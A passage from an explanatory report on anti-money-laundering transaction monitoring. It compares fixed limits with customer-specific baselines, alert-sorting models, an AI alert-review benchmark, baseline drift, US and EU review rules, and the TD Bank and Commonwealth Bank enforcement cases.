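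In all five rows, "suspicious" means that the bank reported the activity or that its staff thought it should. Some people count false positives at a later stage, among the reports themselves. AML Intelligence quotes Mijs, of the European Banking Federation, as saying that 90% of suspicious activity reports are "so-called false positives". If 1,000 alerts lead to 40 reports and the authorities pursue four of them, 96% of the alerts are false by the bank's count and 90% of the reports are false by Mijs's. If only the four pursued cases count as true, 99.6% of the alerts are false.

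The difference between the false-positive share and the false-positive rate causes even more confusion. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) describes a machine-learning system with false positives below 3%, compared with over 95% for rule-based systems. If the 3% is a rate and the 95% is a share, the new system may be no better than the old ones. At the example bank with 100,000 accounts, a 3% rate would mean a share of about 97% if the system still caught 80 of the 100 criminals.

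### Profiles and thresholds in phone fraud

*Adaptive Fraud Detection* (Fawcett and Provost, 1997), the study of cloned mobile phones mentioned above, was an early direct test of customer-specific monitoring. It used four months of call records from the New York area.

In the first of its three steps, the DC-1 system compared the fraudulent and legitimate calls within each of 879 accounts and looked for rules that separated them, such as "a call at night from the Bronx". It had to do this account by account because such a call is ordinary for a customer who lives in the Bronx. The search produced 3,630 rules that applied to at least two accounts, and the system kept 99 of them.

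The program then measured how often each customer's calls fitted each rule over 30 days without fraud, and scored later days by how far they exceeded that level. Finally, it learned a weight for each score and the weighted sum needed for an alert. The final version used 11 of these measures.

Fawcett and Provost tested it on 5,000 account-days, each covering one customer's calls on one day. A fifth of them contained fraud. They put the cost of a false alarm at $5 of an analyst's time and the cost of a missed day at $0.40 for each minute of fraudulent calls. The accuracy figures below are for thresholds chosen to minimise errors, and the costs are for thresholds chosen to minimise cost:

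| Detector | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alert on every account-day | 20% | $20,000 |
| Never alert | 80% | $18,111 |
| Calls that overlap or are impossibly far apart | 82% | $17,578 |
| "High Usage", based on total airtime | 88% | $6,938 |
| Best single DC-1 measure (evening calls) | 89% | $7,940 |
| Thirteen hand-built methods combined | 90% | $6,557 |
| DC-1 | 92% | $5,403 |

Accuracy is a poor way to compare these detectors. A system that never raises an alert is 80% accurate in this test, and would be 99.9% accurate at the bank with 100 criminal accounts in 100,000. Cost distinguishes the detectors better. The evening-call measure is slightly more accurate than High Usage but costs about $1,000 more, presumably because the days it misses contain more fraudulent calls.

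DC-1 cost 22% less than High Usage in the 1997 paper, but both methods were customer-specific. High Usage measured each day's airtime in standard deviations above that customer's own mean. The saving therefore came from choosing better things to measure and combining them, and the test provides little evidence about what a bank gains by replacing a uniform limit with customer profiles.

An earlier version of the study may come closer to that comparison. In *Combining Data Mining and Machine Learning for Effective User Profiling*, Fawcett and Provost (1996) describe High Usage as an alert on any day when airtime exceeded a threshold, which seems to be one limit for all customers. High Usage cost $6,069 and DC-1 cost $5,442, a saving of only 10%. Costs typically varied by about $300 between runs, so DC-1's advantage is fairly small. A hand-built detector did best in that version, with 94% accuracy,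 but Fawcett and Provost later found that some of its parts came from accounts that were also in the test data. With separate data, its accuracy fell to 90%.

The figures may still understate the cost of High Usage. Fawcett and Provost point out that its false alarms annoy a phone company's best customers, which may cost the company much more than $5 per alarm. Similarly, a bank with a €50,000 limit for all customers risks annoying the importer with false alarms.

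Almost three decades later, banking has few comparable studies. The card-fraud test by Weston and colleagues favoured peer groups over a single baseline but did not quantify the difference. The closest study on money laundering, described by Nie and colleagues, used K-means clustering and then adjusted the thresholds of monitoring rules. This reduced alerts by 5.4% and customers with alerts by 1.6%, without losing suspicious cases. A bank with 1,000 alerts a month would save 54 reviews, which may not cover the cost of maintaining the clusters. No published study seems to have compared how much laundering a uniform limit and a customer-specific baseline detect among the same bank's customers.

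### A second model that sorts the alerts

In several studies of real bank data, the monitoring rules stay as they are, and a second model trained on the results of past alerts predicts which new alerts deserve a review.

Jullum and colleagues (2020) used data from the Norwegian bank DNB (unrelated to the Dutch supervisor DNB). According to Jensen and Iosifidis, Jullum and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees, which add together the outputs of many small decision trees, to distinguish 750 transactions that the bank had reported from 16,192 that it had flagged and dismissed (1,260 of them only after a thorough inquiry) and another 16,192 that it had never flagged. The model used the customer's background, behaviour and previous alerts. To compare it with the bank's existing system, Jullum and colleagues asked what proportion of transactions each would have to flag to catch a given fraction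 of the reported ones.

Including the unflagged transactions improved the results. A model trained only on alerts can learn how reported alerts differ from dismissed ones, but not how either differs from ordinary payments. Jensen and Iosifidis explain that a bank can use such a model to raise new alerts only under certain assumptions, including that every kind of suspicious customer has some chance of triggering the old rules. The student who received €21,200 had no chance of triggering a €50,000 limit.

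Eddin and colleagues applied the second model only to transfers that the rules had already flagged. Their data covered about a year at an undisclosed bank and included roughly half a million flagged transfers between 400,000 accounts. They trained 50 models on the oldest 60% of the period, used the next 10% to choose the best, and tested it on the most recent 30%. They then measured how many suspicious accounts the model would still flag if it removed 80% of the false positives.

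With about 100 measures of each account's payments, it kept close to 80% of the suspicious ones. These were sums, averages and counts over periods from one day to two months, and comparisons between short and long periods. The model improved by 11.6 percentage points when it also knew how many other accounts each account and its direct contacts had dealt with. For a bank with 10,000 alerted accounts, of which 3% are suspicious, the results would look roughly like this:

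| What decides which alerts to review | Alerts left | Suspicious accounts kept | False-positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 10,000 | 300 | 97% |
| Rules, then a random choice of 20% | 2,000 | 60 | 97% |
| Rules, then a model with account measures | 2,180 | 240 | 89% |
| The same, with numbers of counterparties | 2,215 | 275 | 88% |

Even with 80% of the false positives removed, 88% of the remaining alerts are false. The bank avoids 7,785 reviews but misses 25 more suspicious accounts, or one for every 311 reviews avoided. At €50 a review, that is worthwhile unless missing a suspicious account costs more than about €15,600.

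A third kind of information, how close an account was to known suspicious ones, was more useful when the bank learned the outcomes of cases quickly. The program followed 50 random chains of payments from each account until each chain reached a known suspicious account or ran out. If the bank learned every outcome immediately, the share of suspicious accounts that were kept rose by 13.4 percentage points. Investigations take time, though, and with a seven-day delay the best gain was 6.4 points. Eddin and colleagues concluded that a bank with such a delay could leave this information out and use only the numbers of counterparties.

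It is hard to say how much of this saving came from customer-specific baselines. The rules and their thresholds stayed the same, so the whole saving came from adding the second model. Most of that model's ability to sort alerts came from account measures, but the published results don't separate those that use a customer-specific baseline from those that don't. For example, the ratio of an account's past week to its past two months compares the account with its own history, while the total for the past week is not adjusted for whether the customer is a student or an importer.

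The second model also can't find cases that the rules missed. If the rules raise no alert on the student, the model never runs on that account, so at best it adds no missed cases. A bank may catch more if it separately decides to use the time it saves to lower its thresholds.

Banks have been slow to replace their rules. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025) repeats an earlier finding that using machine learning instead of rules is "more of an aspiration than a current reality". However, Google Cloud says that banks in several jurisdictions use its machine-learning product as their main system for transaction monitoring. It advertises two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity and over 60% fewer false positives, "as measured by HSBC", a customer. These results would be much better than those of a model that only sorts alerts, because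 they include cases that the old system missed, but the seller chose the figures and they come from one customer.

### Why the evidence is weak

Nearly all of these studies rely on labels, which are past decisions about which activity was suspicious and come mostly from earlier alerts. Suppose criminals use 100 accounts at a bank, its rules raise alerts on 40 of them, and reviewers report 30. A model that flags 27 of those 30 has caught 90% of the suspicious accounts by the usual measure, but only 27% of the accounts that criminals use. Nobody can calculate the second figure, because the bank doesn't know that criminals use the other 70.

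Adding unflagged transactions, as Jullum and colleagues did, doesn't fix this, because the model would still have few or no examples of the kinds of laundering that the bank's rules never catch. They also had to treat all 16,192 unflagged transactions as legitimate. If one in 1,000 was criminal, only about 16 labels would be wrong, which is unlikely to do much damage.

A report to the authorities is not proof of crime either. In Finland, banks reported more than 10,000 suspicious transactions in 2019, and according to Finance Finland, an industry association, very few led to a pre-trial investigation or charges. The rest weren't necessarily innocent. Lannoo and Parlour suggest that the authorities follow up so few reports because they may lack the capability, capacity or political direction. Banks usually hear little about what happened to a report, so they can't correct the label.

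Researchers can add errors when they process labels. Eddin and colleagues marked an account as suspicious on any day when it took part in a reported transaction, whether as sender or receiver. If a launderer paid rent from criminal money and the bank reported the payment, the landlord's account would count as suspicious too. Suspicious accounts therefore always come in connected pairs, which probably makes measures based on connections look better than they are.

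Errors can also lead to more errors. ACAMS Today's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a customer who withdraws cash on consecutive days for an innocent reason. The pattern looks like structuring, the splitting of cash transactions to stay under a reporting threshold, so the bank files a report and then reviews the customer frequently. Those reviews can lead to more reports, and a model that takes previous alerts into account, like the Norwegian one, will score the customer higher each time. The same mechanism helped launderers at NatWest, where the software learned from alerts that reviewers had wrongly closed.

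Phone companies have better labels than banks, since a victim of fraud sees the calls on a bill and complains. Even so, Fawcett and Provost had to clean their data. The company often refunded every call within a range of dates, including some that the customer had made. The refund process also overwrote certain fields, so the program learned to treat a cell-site number of zero as a strong sign of fraud. They found five or six such values and removed the records that contained them. A bank could make the same mistake with any field that its investigators fill in only when they file a report.

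Many banks have too few reports to learn from. The average US community bank files fewer than one a week, according to Thomson Reuters, and Zhang and Trubey's data contained only 34. If a model catches 31 of 34, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 76% to 98%.

Other researchers can rarely check the results, because banks keep their data private. Jensen and Iosifidis found only one public data set, which covers bitcoin transactions. In one test on it, seven methods that look for unusual activity without using labels did much worse than a model trained with labels. This is a reason for caution about relying on deviation scores alone. But the labels used to train the better model came from the same source as those used to test it, and bitcoin transactions don't come with the kind of customer history a bank has.

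### Whether cheap AI review changes the trade-off

The main argument against a low threshold is the cost of reviewing false alerts. If an AI model could review an alert for €1 instead of €50, a bank could afford to review many more. In late 2026, Bretton AI released L1 AML Bench, a test of how well AI models review alerts. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports the results for 14 leading models on 79 cases.

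A model passed a case only if it correctly decided whether to escalate it and wrote an accurate record that would stand up to scrutiny. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43% of cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37%. On average, the models agreed with human analysts' decisions 65% of the time, but only 28% of attempts also met the standard for the record. The average pass rate was 13% in cases with ten or more counterparties. Most wrong decisions were errors of judgement by models that had the right data.

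For a bank, the kind of error matters more than the pass rate. Eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they escalated harmless cases. According to Randall, every model failed the same 24 of the 79 cases, so comparing several models' answers would not have helped with those.

Bretton sells AI-based alert review to banks, so it has an interest in showing that a general model isn't enough by itself. Its *AI-native managed services for AML* shows that its own service still uses teams of about ten human analysts. The benchmark also treats the analysts' decisions as correct, so it has the same problem with labels. The 65% agreement doesn't carry over directly to a real alert queue. If 4% of alerts were suspicious, a program that closed every alert would agree with good analysts 96% of the time.

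The restaurant example from the section on thresholds still gives an idea of the economics. Suppose that an AI review costs €1, that the model is right about 65% of suspicious cases and 65% of innocent ones, and that a person then reviews whatever it escalates and always decides correctly. The results for a year are:

| Monthly cash deposits | Who reviews | Cost | Suspicious cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
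| €20,000 to €22,000 (360 cases, 12 suspicious) | Nobody | €0 | 0 |
| | People | €18,000 | 12 |
| | AI, then people | €6,840 | About 8 |
| Over €22,000 (240 cases, 18 suspicious) | People | €12,000 | 18 |
| | AI, then people | €4,710 | About 12 |

In the lower band, each suspicious case costs about €880 to find with AI and €1,500 without it. If the bank has no staff to review this band, the AI finds eight cases that would otherwise go unnoticed. In the upper band, where people already review every alert, using AI instead saves €7,290 but finds about six fewer suspicious cases, a saving of roughly €1,160 for each case lost. A bank willing to spend €1,500 to find a suspicious case shouldn't accept that. At this level of accuracy, AI review makes sense for alerts that nobody would otherwise read, but much less sense as a replacement for the people who read the rest. A better model would change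 this conclusion, and a bank can repeat the calculation with its own measured error rates.

A uniform limit also wastes less money when reviewing alerts is cheap. If the bank lowered its limit to €20,000 for every customer, it would catch the student, and closing the importer's alert each month would cost €1. But the model can close that alert correctly only if it has data showing that €900,000 is normal for the importer. The bank would still need a baseline for each customer, but would use it to review alerts instead of to raise them.

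## Keeping a baseline current as behaviour changes

Baselines describe past behaviour, so they will go out of date whether a bank uses them to raise or review alerts. Drift is a change in normal behaviour over time that makes a baseline or threshold out of date. It can affect one customer or all of them. A threshold can also stop working when criminals change their methods, even if honest customers behave as before.

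| What has changed | Score against the customer's own past | Score against peers | What the bank should update |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer | Unusual | Unusual | That customer's baseline, after a review |
| The whole population | Unusual for nearly everyone | Ordinary | The baselines of the whole group |
| Criminals' methods | Often ordinary | Often ordinary | The rules, or the quantities they measure |

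### Telling the three apart

Suppose the restaurant starts a delivery service and its receipts rise from €40,000 to €60,000 a month. With a standard deviation of €6,000, its score is 3.3, while other restaurants' scores haven't changed. A reviewer asks the owner about the increase and, if the answer is credible, updates only this restaurant's baseline.

Suppose the bank has 2,000 restaurants like this one, and all of them raise their prices by 10%. Each restaurant's average score rises only from 0 to 0.67, but the total number of alerts rises from about three a month to about 20. Tracking the group's median score and recalculating all 2,000 baselines together when it moves makes more sense than having reviewers close those alerts one at a time every month.

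A change in the population can also make a rule too loose, which is harder to notice because nobody complains about missing alerts. If diners switch to a new payment app, the typical share of cash might fall from 30% of receipts to 15%. A rule that still alerts only above 45% would miss a restaurant with 40% cash, even though that restaurant is now about six standard deviations above its peers.

A pandemic distorts the baseline. Suppose the restaurant receives €8,000 in each of six months of closure and €40,000 in each of the other six. The mean for the year is €24,000 and the standard deviation is about €16,700, so the threshold of three standard deviations above the mean rises from €58,000 to about €74,000, although the business hasn't grown. The bank should leave the closed months out of the baseline for normal trading. During the closure, it should compare the restaurant with its peers,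 because a restaurant that still receives €40,000 while the others receive €8,000 looks normal compared with its own history.

Changes in crime are the hardest to find in a bank's own figures. Suppose a bank has 100,000 accounts, 100 of them criminal, and each month its system catches 80 of the criminal accounts and wrongly flags 999 innocent ones. If the criminals change their methods and the system now catches only 40, monthly alerts fall from 1,079 to 1,039. A drop of under 4% would look like ordinary variation. The false-positive share rises from about 93% to 96%, but it would also rise if half of the criminals had left the bank.

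Better evidence comes from outside the alerts. If the police ask about ten accounts each year, and the system had flagged eight of the ten in past years but only three of this year's, the bank has reason to suspect that its rules no longer match how criminals behave, though ten cases is a small sample. Refreshing the baselines won't help, because they still describe honest customers correctly. The bank needs a new rule or a new quantity to measure, such as how fast money leaves the account.

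### Choosing how quickly the baseline forgets

A rolling window is the simplest way to keep a customer's baseline current. Each month the bank adds the newest total, drops the oldest and recalculates the mean. Every total has equal weight until it is dropped, after which it has no effect on the mean.

An exponentially weighted average fades old months out gradually. The bank chooses a weight *a* between 0 and 1 and calculates

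new average = (1 − *a*) × old average + *a* × this month's total

If *a*, the weight of the latest month, is 0.1, the old average is €40,000 and the restaurant receives €50,000, the new average is €41,000. The month before the latest then has a weight of 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on. The bank needs to store only one number for each customer. It should test each month against the old average before updating, so that the month isn't part of its own baseline.

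The table compares several choices, again with an alert at €18,000 (three standard deviations) above the average. In the third column, the restaurant's receipts grow by €1,700 every month. In the last, they jump from €40,000 to €70,000 and stay there.

| Baseline | Average age of the data | First alert under steady growth | Alerts after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 3 months | 2 months | Never | 2 |
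| Last 12 months | 6.5 months | Never | 5 |
| Last 24 months | 12.5 months | Month 15 | 10 |
| Weighted, *a* = 0.3 | 3.3 months | Never | 2 |
| Weighted, *a* = 0.1 | 10 months | Never | 5 |
| Weighted, *a* = 0.05 | 20 months | Month 15 | 10 |
| Frozen at €40,000 | Rises every month | Month 11 | One every month |

A baseline calculated over a short period soon adjusts to the jump, which saves reviewers from repeated alerts on a change they have already explained. But it adjusts even if nobody has explained the change or looked at the account. After two alerts, the three-month baseline has risen enough that €70,000 no longer triggers one. It is also a less reliable estimate because it uses so few months of data.

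### Why steady growth raises no alert

The "never" entries follow from a short calculation. Let *e* be the gap between this month's receipts and the average that the bank tests them against. The monthly update raises the average by *a* × *e*, which closes that part of the gap. Receipts then grow by *g*. So

next month's gap = (1 − *a*) × *e* + *g*

The gap stops widening when next month's gap equals this month's:

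*e* = (1 − *a*) × *e* + *g*, so *a* × *e* = *g* and *e* = *g* / *a*

The same result follows intuitively, because the data in the average have a mean age of 1/*a* months and the customer has grown by *g* in each of those months.

With *a* = 0.1 and growth of €1,700 a month, the gap approaches €1,700 / 0.1 = €17,000. The alert threshold is €18,000 above the average, so the gap never reaches it. After *n* months of growth the gap is (*g*/*a*) × [1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*], which gives these figures:

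| Month | Receipts | Weighted average before the month | Gap from the average | Gap from a frozen €40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €41,700 | €40,000 | €1,700 | €1,700 |
| 11 | €58,700 | €47,000 | €11,700 | €18,700 |
| 24 | €80,800 | €65,200 | €15,600 | €40,800 |
| 36 | €101,200 | €84,600 | €16,600 | €61,200 |

After three years the restaurant's turnover is two and a half times what it was, and the weighted average has produced no alert. A baseline fixed at €40,000 would have produced one in month 11.

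This calculation assumes that receipts grow smoothly and that the standard deviation stays at €6,000, but neither assumption is quite realistic. If receipts also vary around the trend by the usual €6,000, they will exceed the threshold in about four months out of ten once the gap is near €17,000, and somebody will notice. But a bank that keeps recalculating the mean will normally recalculate the standard deviation too, and growth increases it. The standard deviation over 12 months of this growth is about €8,600, which puts the threshold about €25,700 above the average and reduces alerts to roughly one month in 13.

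### A slow reference beside the fast one

Most customers whose activity grows gradually are simply doing well, but the change can also be deliberate. A bank therefore shouldn't rely on a self-updating average as its only record of what is normal.

One remedy is to keep a second, slower reference, such as the level a reviewer last confirmed, and to raise an alert if receipts are too far above either one. For the growing restaurant, the slow reference triggers an alert in month 11. The reviewer finds that the owner has added a terrace, confirms €58,700 as the new level and records the reason. Growth at the same pace leads to further alerts in months 22 and 33. The three reviews cost €150 over three years, at €50 each, whereas without the slow reference there would be none. The slow reference must move only when a person has confirmed the change, because if the software resets it automatically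 every 11 months, it is just a second average with a longer delay.

The fast average is still necessary, particularly for customers whose business has shrunk. If the restaurant's receipts fall to €25,000 a month, the threshold based on the frozen reference is still €58,000, so an extra €33,000 could pass through without triggering an alert. Once the fast average has adjusted to the lower receipts, its threshold is €43,000.

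The bank can also compare the two references with each other. Random variation mostly cancels out in the weighted average, whose own standard deviation is

€6,000 × √[*a* / (2 − *a*)] = €6,000 × √(0.1 / 1.9) = about €1,400

An alert set to trigger when the fast average is three of these standard deviations (about €4,100) above the slow reference would flag the restaurant in month 8, when receipts are still only €53,600. A test of single months would flag it three months later. The fast average is poor at detecting sudden events, though, because one month's excess raises it by only a tenth of that excess.

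The bank can also compare a customer with its peers. If similar restaurants have grown by 10% in the three years, a restaurant that has grown by 153% stands out even if its growth was steady. The comparison can't distinguish a popular restaurant from a dishonest one, so the bank can use it only to decide which customers to question.

The third remedy applies when the bank knows of an event that could explain the change. The earlier estimate for the restaurant was 1.6 meals a day per seat, at €25 each on 25 days a month. If the owner doubles the seats from 40 to 80, the same calculation gives €80,000 a month. Receipts of €76,000 would fit that estimate, and the bank could start a new baseline from the date of the expansion instead of waiting for the old months to lose their influence. Receipts of €150,000 would require three meals a day per seat, almost twice the earlier figure, so the expansion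 would explain only part of them. The reviewer should record both the event and how large a change it can explain.

### When US rules require an update

In the United States, banks update customer information mainly in response to events. Under the FFIEC's chapter on due diligence, a bank that learns from its monitoring that this information has materially changed should update it and, if the change affects the risk, reassess the customer's rating. Banks have no categorical duty to update the information continuously or at fixed intervals, although they may schedule periodic reviews according to risk. A bank's procedures should set out when reviews take place, who does them and who may change a customer's risk profile.

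The chapter lists circumstances that may call for a review. Some are changes in the customer's job, business operations or ownership. Others come from outside, such as a subpoena or other law enforcement inquiry, or negative news. The monitoring system may also raise red flags or detect significant, unexplained changes in account activity. The last circumstance is the time since the bank gathered the information.

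Most of these triggers would not prompt an update for the growing restaurant. The business has not been sold, the bank has not received a subpoena, and the fast average shows no significant change in activity. A bank that relies on its monitoring to prompt updates therefore needs a reference that doesn't adjust to the customer's recent activity. The time since the last review is the only trigger on the list that works even if nobody has noticed a change.

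FinCEN's November 2026 proposal would remove one routine occasion for checking customer information. Banks used to have to identify and verify a company's owners each time it opened a new account. FinCEN lifted this requirement in February, and Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) reports that the proposal would write that relief into the rule. After the first account, a bank would identify the owners again when its risk-based procedures required it, or when it learned facts that "would reasonably call into question the reliability" of its records, according to the Treasury fact sheet quoted by Díaz Santos. Comments close on 19 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes expanded customer checks for financial firms* (2026).

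When a company opened three accounts in five years, the bank used to have three chances to discover a new owner. Under the proposal, the second and third accounts would no longer automatically provide that chance. This would save work when nothing has changed, but the bank would depend more on learning of changes by other means.

### When EU rules require an update

The EU's new regulation adds a deadline for reviews. RegTech Analyst's *Inside the 2026 KYC/AML outlook for financial institutions* gives the maximum interval as one year for higher-risk customers and five years for others, with earlier updates whenever circumstances change or relevant new information emerges. The deadline alone would be a weak safeguard for the restaurant because, growing at €1,700 a month, it would reach €60,400 after one year but €142,000 after five.

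The first part of AMLA's guidelines of December 2026 explains how to keep customer information up to date between those dates. Abbott Pugh quotes the main paragraphs on companies. Changes in legal form, in ownership or in the people authorised to act for a customer may trigger a review, and firms should use company registers and public databases to detect them, because payments may not reveal such changes. For example, if the restaurant's owner sells it to a stranger and receipts stay at €40,000, every deviation score stays near zero.

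Under the final guidelines, firms may combine official registers, commercial data and reliable open sources. AMLA considered a more prescriptive option but rejected it, so the guidelines don't specify which registers a firm must use. Where a firm has to verify information, the customer's own statement is not enough. If a business owner attributes higher receipts to a new terrace and the bank needs to verify this, the owner should expect to be asked for a permit or an invoice.

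Inactive customers still get a review, but a lighter one. A dormant account has a baseline of zero, and the bank can't tell from transaction statistics that somebody else now controls it. For a low-risk company with no activity, the bank can check business registers for a change of owner or legal form.

The June draft also covered reviews in which a firm couldn't obtain updated information. According to CMS, the firm could temporarily suspend or restrict transactions before ending the relationship, provided that it managed the risks. The Electronic Money Association objected that the draft set no limit on how long "temporary" could last, so customers could face prolonged restrictions. This is a fair objection in the restaurant's case, because the restaurant has wages to pay at the end of the month.

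The association also welcomed a provision of the draft that lets an early review reset the timetable for the next periodic one. This avoids duplicate work but can leave old figures in place. Suppose the bank reviews the restaurant in its fourth year because a co-owner has left, checks the new ownership and restarts the five-year clock. Unless the reviewer also checked turnover, that figure could be nine years old by the next review. The bank can prevent this by dating each field in the profile separately and restarting the clock only for the fields it has checked.

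### TD Bank's unchanged rules

Accurate customer records don't help much if the monitoring rules are out of date. TD Bank, one of the ten largest banks in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, among other offences (U.S. Department of Justice, *TD Bank Pleads Guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and Money Laundering Conspiracy Violations in $1.8B Resolution*, 2024).

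From at least 2014 until late 2022, the bank added no new monitoring scenarios (its term for rules) and made no material changes to the existing ones. During that time it introduced Zelle, a service for fast transfers between individuals, without making sure it monitored those payments properly. It also chose not to monitor most cheques or any domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries wages and direct debits. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank did not monitor about $18.3 trillion of transactions, 92% of the total by value.

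Customer-specific baselines wouldn't have solved this. If the restaurant's diners start paying €12,000 of its €40,000 a month through a new app, and the bank doesn't pass those payments to its monitoring software, the monitored total falls to €28,000. The baseline falls with it and looks up to date, but €200,000 could arrive through the app without an alert. The bank could expose the gap with a simple monthly check, dividing the value of the payments the software processed by the value in the bank's ledger. The result would be 70% for the restaurant, and would have been 8% for TD Bank over those six years.

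TD Bank's regulators and internal auditors had repeatedly raised concerns with its managers about its monitoring. The Department of Justice blames what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets were not to grow from year to year even though profits and risks did. The budget kept TD Bank from changing its monitoring rules, whereas U.S. Bank had set its thresholds according to how many reviewers it had.

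Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. It is hard to say how much of that money better rules would have stopped. The largest network moved more than $470 million, mostly through big cash deposits, and gave employees gift cards worth over $57,000 to keep processing the deposits. In another scheme, five employees helped supply the cash cards that launderers used to withdraw money in Colombia. Up-to-date rules could have flagged cash withdrawals made abroad soon after deposits at home, but somebody would still have had to act on the alerts. The bank and its parent agreed to pay over $1.8 billion in the criminal case, and penalties from regulators brought the total to about $3 billion.

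FinCEN's April 2026 proposal on anti-money-laundering programmes addresses this kind of neglect. It would leave the duty of ongoing customer due diligence unchanged in substance, according to Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), but it puts more weight on keeping the whole programme current. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a bank would have to update its risk assessment when it introduced new products, entered new markets or served new types of customer. Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* reports that the bank would also have to update its policies and controls "promptly" after any change that it knows significantly alters its risks. Because this duty depends on what the bank knows, it leaves some room for a bank that avoids finding out, so the separate requirement for independent testing matters.

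A new version of the monitoring rules may miss cases that the old one caught. Under AMLA's June draft, a firm that materially changed its monitoring logic would have to follow a documented transition and validation process. PayTechLaw's *AMLA Consults on Guidelines for the Ongoing Monitoring of Business Relationships* adds that firms shouldn't adopt a vendor's default settings without validating them.

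A bank can compare an old rule with its updated version by running both on the same payments for a few months. Suppose the old cash rule for restaurants raises 50 alerts a month and the new one raises 45, with 30 in common. The totals differ by only five, but the bank should look first at the 20 alerts that only the old rule raised, because it would lose those by switching. If reviewers find two suspicious cases among those 20 and four among the 15 that only the new rule raised, the new rule is probably better, but the bank could also keep the part of the old rule that caught the two cases the new one missed.

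## When a fixed limit works better for a bank

A bank that sets one cap for every account doesn't have to update averages or maintain peer groups. Supporters of fixed limits also argue that they work from an account's first day, put a ceiling on losses, act before the money moves and are easy to explain and audit. Some of these advantages belong only to caps, since a fixed alert threshold doesn't put a ceiling on losses.

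### The most that can be lost

Suppose a thief gains access to the restaurant's account, and the bank caps outgoing payments at €15,000 a day. Then

maximum loss = cap × number of periods before someone intervenes

If the owner notices on the third day and the bank blocks the account, the loss is at most 3 × €15,000 = €45,000. The bank can calculate this maximum in advance, without knowing how the thief will behave.

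To work out how much a thief could take under a cap, a bank has to count the cap's periods carefully. If the thief starts at 23:00 on Monday and the bank blocks the account at 05:00 on Wednesday, only 30 hours have passed, but a cap that resets at midnight has allowed three days' worth of payments. A cap on the total in any 24-hour period would have allowed two days' worth. A cap on each payment limits the total only if the bank also limits the number of payments.

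The ceiling comes from blocking payments, not from using the same figure for everyone. A cap of three times the restaurant's average month, or €120,000, limits the loss just as firmly, provided that the average stays put. If the average updates itself and gives the latest month a weight of 10%, a launderer who uses the whole cap raises it by 20% every month:

0.9 × €40,000 + 0.1 × €120,000 = €48,000

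By the twelfth month the cap is about €892,000. Over the year, €4.75 million could pass through the account, compared with €1.44 million under a cap fixed at €120,000. A bank can use a baseline to choose a cap, but a person should approve any increase.

### History, speed and the cost of one figure

A fixed cap needs no history from the customer, so it protects a new account when a baseline is least reliable. The bank still needs data on its customers as a whole to estimate how many legitimate payments the cap will block.

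The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires instant payments to reach the payee's account within 10 seconds, which leaves no time for a person to review them. Software can calculate a deviation score in that time, but most alerts are false, so the bank would have to refuse or release the payment without knowing which was right.

Banks compared the names on each transfer with sanctions lists. The European Parliament and Council note that the large majority of flagged transfers turned out to be harmless, but banks couldn't check flagged instant transfers in time, so they rejected them. An EU regulation now requires banks to check their own customers against the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day instead of screening each instant transfer against those lists.

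A fixed limit stays the same while prices rise. With inflation of 3% a year, a €10,000 cap is worth only about €5,500 in today's money after 20 years, so it blocks more and more ordinary payments. However, the bank has only one number to correct.

The more serious drawback, as with the €50,000 limit in the first section, is that no single figure suits both the student and the importer. A cap of €15,000 a day would let a thief empty the student's account with one payment and still stop most of the importer's business.

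### Commonwealth Bank's deposit machines

A case in Australia shows what can happen without a daily cap. Commonwealth Bank's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018) reports that the bank agreed to settle a lawsuit with AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency.

In May 2012 the bank introduced machines that counted cash and immediately credited it to an account, where it was available for transfer abroad. A machine accepted at most 200 notes at a time, or A$20,000, but people could deposit anonymously and as many times a day as they liked, so the possible loss had no upper limit. Monthly cash deposits grew from under A$0.9 million at five machines to about A$1.7 billion at 805 machines five years later.

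AUSTRAC's *Amended Statement of Claim* (2017) describes how launderers used the deposit machines. (The bank denied some of the alleged breaches, and AUSTRAC did not pursue those.) Between December 2014 and August 2015, one syndicate paid about A$20.6 million into 30 accounts, 29 of them in false names, and sent nearly all of it abroad. Of its 2,525 machine deposits, 2,462 were under A$10,000, the amount at which Australian banks must report a cash transaction. The machines' own limit was A$20,000, so it hardly affected the launderers.

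In December 2015 AUSTRAC warned several banks that the lack of daily limits, together with anonymous deposits, was a "significant vulnerability". Commonwealth Bank reviewed its deposit machines in July 2016 and judged the remaining risk low because its monitoring was finding suspicious deposits. It introduced its first daily cap in November 2017, after AUSTRAC had sued it.

That cap was A$20,000 a day per card for cash paid into a personal account with the bank's own cards. It did not cover business accounts or other banks' cards, and the bank did not limit the number of cards, so someone with five cards could deposit A$100,000 a day into one account. In April 2018 the bank changed the cap to A$10,000 a day for each account, whatever card people used.

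Some businesses got a higher cap, such as shops where keeping the day's takings overnight would put staff at risk. The bank had to assess how much cash each business needed to deposit before granting these exceptions, so the cap still relied partly on expected activity.

In a separate monitoring fault, the bank merged data from two systems in October 2012, and the field that marked an account as personal or commercial stayed blank for 778,370 accounts. The monitoring rules for single accounts depended on that field, so they did not always raise alerts when they should have. The bank discovered the error in June 2014 and finished repairing the accounts in October 2015. Nobody can know how many transactions went unmonitored, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018), the judgment that imposed an A$700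 million penalty for all the bank's breaches.

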